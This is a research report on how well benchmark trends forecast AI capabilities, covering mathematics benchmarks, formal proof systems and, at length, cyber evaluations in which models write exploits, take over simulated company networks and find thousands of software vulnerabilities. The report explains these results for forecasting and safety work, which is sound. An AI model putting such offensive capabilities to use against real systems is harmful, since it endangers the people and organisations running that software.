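- Seed-Prover solved just over half in July 2025.
- Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 88% in December 2025. It also solved 80% of a newer graduate-level set called FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, which is at the level of doctoral exams and beyond.

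PutnamBench scores rose from near zero to 88% in about a year and a half, about as fast as FrontierMath scores. A forecaster could easily have missed this. In September 2025, Epoch AI found some early progress on PutnamBench, but not enough for a confident timeline. Epoch's mathematics charts covered only general-purpose models, and by then a specialised prover had already solved half the problems. Forecasting when *any* system will reach a given level requires tracking both general-purpose models and specialised provers.

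Formalizing research mathematics involves a difficulty that scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench do not reflect. Competition problems need only standard facts, which Lean's library mostly contains, but research papers cite deep theorems that may not have been formalized yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a problem of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from first principles a result that the paper could cite. A model may therefore find a proof and still fail a test that requires it in Lean.

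A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with the Lean code released alongside it. They found that the code did not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, in which case Lean has checked the result but not the paper's argument.

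### Testing a forecast against what happened

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the record score on FrontierMath's first three tiers would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, a period that has now passed. The forecast extended an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier record scores over time, with 100% as the upper limit.

For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 on the FrontierMath problems 32 times. One run solved 29% of them, and the 32 runs together solved 46%, with smaller gains from each doubling of the number of runs. Including all other runs on file, from all developers, raised the share solved at least once to 57%. If the next models could reliably solve every problem that some model had already solved, they would score at least 57%, most of the way to 70%. The researcher guessed that even unlimited runs of the models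 then available would solve less than 70%. He allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for those models.

The record was 50% in March 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, so a model passed 70% on time, but with a different answer key. If a third of the original problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the original version. Many of the problems that seemed out of reach in October 2025 may have been wrong. Epoch AI had considered that errors might make a perfect score unattainable, but expected this to have little effect on the fit because most scores were still far below the highest attainable score.

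Tier 4 allows the same test with numbers that anyone can redo. Suppose that a forecaster at the end of January 2026 takes the four scores known by then (5%, 12.5%, 18.75% and 31.25%, at 0, 3, 4 and 6 months after July 2025) and fits an S-curve that ends at 100%. The least-squares fit on the log-odds is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100\%}{1+e^{-(0.362\,t-2.96)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of months since July 2025. The odds of solving a problem double a little faster than every two months. The last column of the next table repeats the fit with an upper limit of 62%, the score of a model that solves all the sound problems and no others. For June and September, when the faults were gone, it gives the predicted share of sound problems.

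| Date | What came | Forecast, limit 100% | Forecast, limit 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 38% | 48% | 43% |
| May 2026 | 48% | 66% | 52% |
| June 2026 (corrected set) | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| September 2026 (corrected set) | 97.6% | 89% | 96% |

The first forecast is 18 percentage points too high in May and 15 too low in June, while the second is never off by more than 5. This agreement is partly luck. There are only four data points, chance alone moves a score of 31% on 48 problems by about 7 percentage points either way, and the 12 repaired problems may be easier or harder than the rest. The systems also worked under different conditions. Most importantly, nobody in January 2026 knew the limit should be near 62%. Still, the comparison suggests that the forecaster's main mistake would have been to trust the answer key, and that the models improved at a fairly steady rate throughout.

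If a benchmark's answers are sound, a curve like this can usefully predict when models will reach a given score, at least over half a year. The scores can also rank models that are far enough apart. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol has 83.0% (34 problems), Claude Fable 5 has 90.2% (37) in the latest count, and GPT-6 Astra has 97.6% (40), so neighbours in this ranking differ by only three problems.

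The curve does not measure performance on open problems. Epoch AI reports that it gave the same three models 68 unsolved Erdős problems and asked for Lean proofs on a budget of $300 each. Sol and Fable 5 solved none, and Astra solved two. This is consistent with the models' ranking on Tier 4, though two solved problems are weak evidence. But a forecaster who had predicted all three Tier 4 scores exactly would have had no basis for predicting that Astra would solve two problems rather than none or twenty.

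## The record in security: test scores and vulnerabilities found

Security offers a much larger sample of real results than two solved Erdős problems. In 2026, AI models found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software while their scores on security tests rose.

### What the security tests measure

To break into a program, an attacker usually has to find a *vulnerability*, which is a weakness in the program, and then write an *exploit*, which uses the weakness to do something the program should prevent, such as running the attacker's own code. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at the other.

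Capture-the-flag exercises mostly test one technique at a time. The Cybench test uses 40 of them from four professional-level competitions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. Natural 20's newsletter article *Anthropic says its new AI model is too dangerous to release* gives the model's Cybench score as 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also says that the model essentially saturated the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own exercises at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert level. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

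CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, using 1,507 that have since been repaired. The model gets a description of each flaw and must write code that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 51%. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's own tests, reports 67% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 83% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has little left to measure. It judges about 5% of the descriptions too vague, and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use only the flaw described.

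Causing a crash is still a long way from taking control of a program. ExploitBench, which came out after Mythos Preview, measures how far a model gets toward full control, giving credit for 16 stages along the way. It uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In July 2026 the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Another new benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws and counts only full control. Its authors told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws probably allow this, so a perfect attacker would score about 65%.

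The longest tests use simulated company networks, or *cyber ranges*. In AISI's range The Last Ones, a model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The best model of about autumn 2024 completed fewer than 2 steps, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned wiki summary of AISI's research. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

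AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. On CyScenarioBench, a similar test by the security company Irregular, Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none of its runs. Mythos Preview completed 29%, and its successor Mythos 5, from June 2026, completed 37%.

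### A trend that proved too slow

AISI also uses its single-skill tasks to estimate a time horizon at 80% success, as described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task, which is well below what recent models can use but keeps results comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

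In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. To check whether the February estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

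Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, then substantially exceeded both trends. A forecaster who started from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have predicted 27 minutes after half a year at the November rate, or 39 at the February rate. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest security model of its time, but even starting from one hour, the faster rate would have given less than two and a half hours. AISI's six longest tasks each take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit.

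AISI calls its curve an imperfect description of past results, not a prediction. Forecasts that extended the curve would have been too low with either doubling time. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the February figure was at first internal to AISI, while the eight-month figure was public. Outsiders who relied on the public figure would have made the larger error.

The results can't show exactly how large the error was, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours and the new models rarely fail even the long tasks. Epoch AI instead estimated the jump by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

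Other studies of earlier models had found rates closer to AISI's February estimate than to its November one. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm working with ten security professionals, measured a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, at 50% success, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software engineering, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's series shortens this only to 4.0 months. The break in the trend is therefore much clearer in security than in programming, although METR and AISI tested somewhat different models.

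In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, describes their gains as among the largest since its testing began but gives no new doubling time. It compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models. The best open model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a shorter delay than the 6 to 10 months seen in most of 2025. Forecasters can use this delay to estimate when a skill will spread, but AISI warns that open models may not repeat the April 2026 jump on the same schedule.

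### What models found in real software

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. A model cannot have memorised one from its training data, which is one reason Anthropic's researchers turned to zero-days once Mythos Preview had largely saturated their benchmarks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file. A copy would read the code, run the program to test for suspected vulnerabilities and write a report. Another copy then judged whether the reported vulnerability was real and important.

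The model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Making many attempts is useful here because a separate program can automatically confirm most memory errors. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 memory bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them were real. Logic flaws, such as a login that admits the wrong person, have no comparable automatic check.

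Some of the findings were in cryptographic libraries, the code that programs use to encrypt data and check signatures. Carlini and colleagues report weaknesses in the most popular ones, including in their implementations of AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting with AES, and TLS, which protects web connections. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. According to Carlini and colleagues, the weaknesses in these libraries were all implementation bugs, so they are evidence about the ability to read programs carefully and provide little evidence about the ability to attack a cryptographic design.

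Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The security company Palo Alto Networks used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of these models' findings were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company adapted the models to its products.

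The number of fixes also rose sharply elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft fixed around 100 vulnerabilities a month. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 and credited AI for the number, according to Hackaday's weekly column *This Week In Security* (2026). By mid-November Hackaday counted over 5,100 for the year. These totals show that AI-assisted searching works on a large scale, but not how much is due to better models and how much to more searching.

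### How many findings people confirmed

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the first totals for reports and repairs in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) gives the later totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
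| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (all rated high or critical by the model) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The high confirmation rate applies only to findings that people reviewed, about one in six of the November candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but low-severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

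Human reviewers also rated many of the flaws as less severe than the model had. In April, contractors working for Anthropic checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But in the May figures, reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752 findings (62%) as high or critical. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, so their ratings are probably the better guide to how much a finding matters.

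Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings did not match the totals on its dashboard. In November the ledger listed 217 repaired flaws, while the dashboard listed 629. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. A duplicate may describe a real flaw, so it does not necessarily count against the model's accuracy, but it is not an additional discovery. In at least 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen AI tools identify several bugs that a different researcher then found independently.

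A forecast of "vulnerabilities found by AI" therefore has to specify whether it counts candidate, confirmed, repaired or exploited vulnerabilities. The November count of candidates is six times the number confirmed and sixty times the number repaired. Anthropic says that human review is the main bottleneck, so a forecast of repairs depends largely on how fast people can work. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued worldwide in 2026, whether found by AI or people, only around 200 were on the US government's list of those known to be exploited.

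### What earlier models found in the same code

Opus 4.6 had already found many vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that it discovered 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. It had also found more than 500 zero-days in other well-tested open-source software. *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), a blog post quoting Anthropic, adds that researchers using Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, including in cryptographic libraries.

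Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. Epoch AI cautions that spending on such searches rose at the same time, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. With a similar budget, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

In the clearest comparison, Anthropic ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in some thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth, and it reached full control ten times. With the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview found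 a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6, much less than the twelvefold difference in Firefox.

Sceptics doubt that Mythos Preview found much that cheaper models would have missed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. The start-up AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a forum review of the arguments, replies that AISLE's results did not hold up when others tested the models under similar conditions.

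The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from the curl project. Its developers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview first searched the code in May. One of the model's five reports was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

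### Whether the scores gave warning

Mythos Preview's largest gain was in writing exploits. A month earlier, Anthropic's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic made this a benchmark, with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts (72%). The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier a real attacker would also have to get past.

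On CyberGym, the rise from 67% to 83% multiplied the odds of success by about 2.4. Using the simple model with a single ability number, a forecaster who assumed that all tasks respond equally to ability could have expected the odds on other security tasks to grow by the same factor.

- For the 7,000 starting points, this predicts between 580 and 640 crashes for Mythos Preview, and it caused just over 600.
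- For the Firefox exploits, it predicts a success rate of between 1% and 3%, and the actual rate was 72%.

The close match on crashes may be partly luck, since it rests on one pair of models, but it may also reflect that CyberGym itself tests the ability to cause crashes. The failure on exploits is too large for chance to explain. Opus 4.6's attempts were not part of a controlled test, but only an enormous difference in conditions could explain the gap. The version of the formula with slopes can fit the result if the exploit task's slope is six or seven times as steep as CyberGym's, but a forecaster would have needed to know that slope before Mythos Preview existed, and two successes in several hundred attempts gave almost no information about it.

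ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the tests that show the jump most clearly, came out only afterwards. Several benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so close to saturation that the two models looked about equal. Epoch AI knows of no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that still separates the best models. Forecasts of that skill therefore have to rely on counts of real findings, which also depend on how much people spend on searching.

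There was still some general warning. AISI's estimates of the pace of progress had been rising, and the 500 zero-days found with Opus 4.6 made it likely that a better model would find many more. Carlini and colleagues did not specifically train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and they attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, scores from outside security might have helped predict the jump, provided someone had measured how closely those scores correlate with the ability to write exploits.

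## Statistical studies of whether one score predicts another

Scores from other fields could have predicted Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits only if abilities in different fields rise together. Researchers have studied whether this happens for benchmarks in general, but rarely for security. Most combine a model's scores into one number and test what else that number predicts.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

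The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including FrontierMath and two security tests, Cybench and ExploitBench.

1. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark, across settings such as thinking effort.
2. It rescales the scores so that pure guessing gives 0% and the highest attainable score gives 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. With about 40% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems faulty, GPT-5.4 Pro's raw 38% becomes about 63%.
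3. A program searches for the ability of every model, and the difficulty and slope of every benchmark, that together best fit all the scores. It uses the formula from educational testing, in the version with slopes.
4. Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how a benchmark's slope affects how much its score rises for the same increase in ECI. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If the ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

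The ECI has risen steadily, though nothing in the method forces it to, since the fit uses no release dates or information about computing power. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The highest score went from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI split the record at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. At 14 points a year, the best models would go from 20% to over 80% on ARC-AGI in one year.

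Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change of pace is real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months of scores. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best for the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A single line did best for WeirdML, though that record includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three series that sped up all lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The faster pace may apply to practical attacks, which a program can also check, but not to theoretical ones.

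The index's own trend has predicted later scores well so far. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues expected the best models to keep improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale (about 13 ECI points). Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, that rate predicts 161 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. Epoch AI has since changed the benchmarks and the fitting method, so the agreement is approximate. But when Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, the prediction was too low, because reasoning models were just arriving.

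### How much one number explains

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks. One such sum explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%.

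Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis in late 2025 on the data behind the ECI. The first component explained only about half of the variation, compared with about four fifths in Ruan and colleagues' data. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests and models. Epoch AI used newer and more varied benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores, while Ruan and colleagues had an almost complete set of scores.

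The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline significant, but it was easy to interpret. It was high for models that did well on office and computer tasks but badly on vision and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, hence its name, "Claudiness".

The analysis describes two possible worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. It treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

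Anyone forecasting discoveries needs to know whether we are in the deep world or the contingent one. In the deep world, research ability should rise along with benchmark scores even if nobody aims for it. In the contingent world, it rises only if developers train for it, so the forecaster has to know their plans. The author suggests testing models on something unusual that none of them has trained on, to see whether the results still track general ability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

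### Forecasts tested on scores held back from the fit

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of past scores, so the better studies hide some scores, fit the formula to the rest and then predict the hidden ones.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. In their main test, they used 47 models to predict the scores of 30 others. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks of *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps, using only models that scored at least ten percentage points lower. The predictions were close, and programming skill was the most useful predictor, but GPT-4's real scores were already public. A stricter test used formulas they had published in May 2024. By September they had checked these against 20 models that did not exist when the formulas were published, including the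 much larger Llama 3.1-405B, and they report that the predictions held. This is good evidence that the formulas work over a few months for the models and tests of 2024.

Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons from a combined index of general ability. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median explained 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both measurements, and Ho and colleagues warn that a close fit is easy to get with so few points. So a combined index is usually a safer predictor than any single test, even one that seems close to what is being predicted.

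Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast Cybench scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the study nearest to this question. They first compared six methods on 38 models and six general benchmarks, always predicting later models' scores from earlier models. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general ability from the date, then the score from that ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points when they measured ability by the first principal component. The error was 9.5 points when they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. They used these ratings to forecast Cybench scores because nearly all leading models had one.

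Methods that start from computing power did worse, and forecasters can rarely use them now. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for the training compute of 27 closed systems and found no figure for 19, including every 2026 release in the sample.

For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a Cybench score of 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best available one. They expected models to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. The January forecast was therefore at least 23 points too low, more than twice the typical error in the earlier test. Models also passed 90% before the predicted interval began.

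The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic ran its own tests and used only 35 of the 40 tasks. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, which would have fitted the forecast well. Sources also disagree about how many attempts Claude Opus 4.6 needed. *Section 3* shows it at 100% on first attempts, while AI World reports that it needed up to 30 attempts per task to reach that score. But the forecast for the best harness was meant to predict the highest score anyone would get, and the actual highest score was clearly above it.

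Pimpale and colleagues had warned of the likely cause, writing that their forecast might be too low because most of their data came from before reasoning models. They also noted that some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the small errors were weak evidence of how accurate a forecast a year ahead would be.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) studies how quickly old scores lose their predictive value. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets of dated questions, results on the most recent year's questions best predicted the next year's results. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test with new problems every month, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the forecast used results on year-old problems instead of month-old ones.

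### From mathematics to security

Models that do well on one mathematics test tend to do well on others. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compares rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests put all models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It finds a tau of 0.88 between MATH-500 and a set of American competition problems, which means the two tests put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order. Between two olympiad-level tests, it finds a tau of 0.99.

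Benchmark scores agree only slightly less across subjects than within them. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, with no separate category for security. It used a different measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Release dates inflate these figures. Any model from 2025 beats any model from 2019 on almost every test, so two tests can rank models alike even if the skills have nothing to do with each other. Statisticians remove this effect with a *partial correlation*. If two scores have correlation $r$ with each other, and each has correlation $d$ with the release date, what remains is

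$$\frac{r-d^2}{1-d^2}$$

If the correlation between models' mathematics and security scores is $r$ = 0.68, and each score has a correlation of 0.6 with release date, the correlation between the two scores after controlling for release date is 0.50. If each score's correlation with release date is 0.8, that figure falls to 0.11, and somebody who knows the date would learn almost nothing about a model's security score from its mathematics score.

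Nobody appears to have published a calculation of whether models' mathematics scores predict their security scores. The data exist, since Epoch AI has an index for mathematics and another that combines about fifteen security benchmarks. The fairest comparison would use models released within a few months of each other, but too few of them may have both kinds of score.

Indirect evidence suggests that the specific link between mathematics and security skill is weak. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that broke AISI's security trend in April 2026, but its ECI, a measure of general ability, rose at about the usual pace. It scored 158.7, only 2.2 points above GPT-5.4 from seven weeks before. In the Claudiness data, models that were better at computer tasks, which make up most security work, tended to be weaker at advanced mathematics after controlling for general ability. That contrast may have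 faded, because a Claude model scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 seven months later.

Security tests mostly measure a model's general ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined the 23 tasks in eight security benchmarks and found that most rank models along the same dimension. Such tests would correlate with mathematics tests simply because both reflect general ability, and they would be poor at detecting a specific skill such as writing exploits.

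Developers know what they trained for, but their accounts differ on whether security skills come from general ability or specific training. Anthropic's researchers attributed Mythos Preview's security skills to general gains, not specific training. But in July 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of Mythos 5 but was well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic presented the gap as deliberate, because it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. Opus 5 has an ECI of 161.6, among the highest of any model, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the gap.

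Both accounts could be true if finding flaws comes with general coding skill and exploit writing depends more on what else is in the training. A model "not specifically trained" for a task could also still have been trained on related work, such as debugging or analysing compiled programs. The released version of Opus 5 also blocks exploit writing, so outside testers would have to rule out refusals as the cause of a low score. If Anthropic's description of Opus 5 is right, a forecast of attack skills depends partly on what developers decide to train, which no one can infer from a mathematics score.

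### Why scores come apart

Contamination weakens the link between scores because it raises one score without raising ability. If a model has seen the answers to a mathematics test, its score on that test no longer helps predict its score on a security test. Faulty questions also weaken the link. Epoch AI's rescaling of the old FrontierMath scores corrects for faulty questions only if the models got none of those questions right.

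Training a model for one field can also weaken the link between scores that usually rise together. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained for security. It scored 75% on a test of matching reported flaws to the type of weakness behind them, and it competed with much larger models on security tests in general. Predicting its security skill from its general ability would have given far too low an estimate, and predicting in the other direction would have given too high a one. Because models from one developer share much of their training, a useful safeguard is to test a prediction formula on a laboratory whose models were all left out when it was fitted. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this with 34 models from ten laboratories. It predicts each laboratory's scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science,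 from their software-engineering scores, using a formula fitted to the other laboratories.

Sometimes two scores under one name aren't comparable because the model or the benchmark has changed. Some early comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI describes as very close to GPT-5.5 in security. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test and found that differences between systems were about a fifth larger on the new version, measured on a logarithmic scale. A doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a curve that joins the two would show faster progress even if the models improved at a constant rate.

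The harness can affect a score more than any of the factors above. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) published two scores for the model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long task.

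On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a gap that large would correspond to about 30 ECI points, or two years of progress at the recent pace. That overstates the effect, because the formula converts tiny score differences near 100% into large differences in ECI points. But even if the second score had been 95%, the gap would correspond to more than 11 points, or about ten months. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare developers, and it is the right one for that purpose. But predicting when *any* system will find a new attack requires knowing what the best harness can do, so a trend measured on a standard harness may give too late a date.

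### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Two tests can correlate highly without measuring what their names suggest. A benchmark called a test of reasoning may largely measure memory or the ability to follow instructions, which psychologists would call a problem of *construct validity*. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found widespread problems in how the benchmarks defined the ability in question, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

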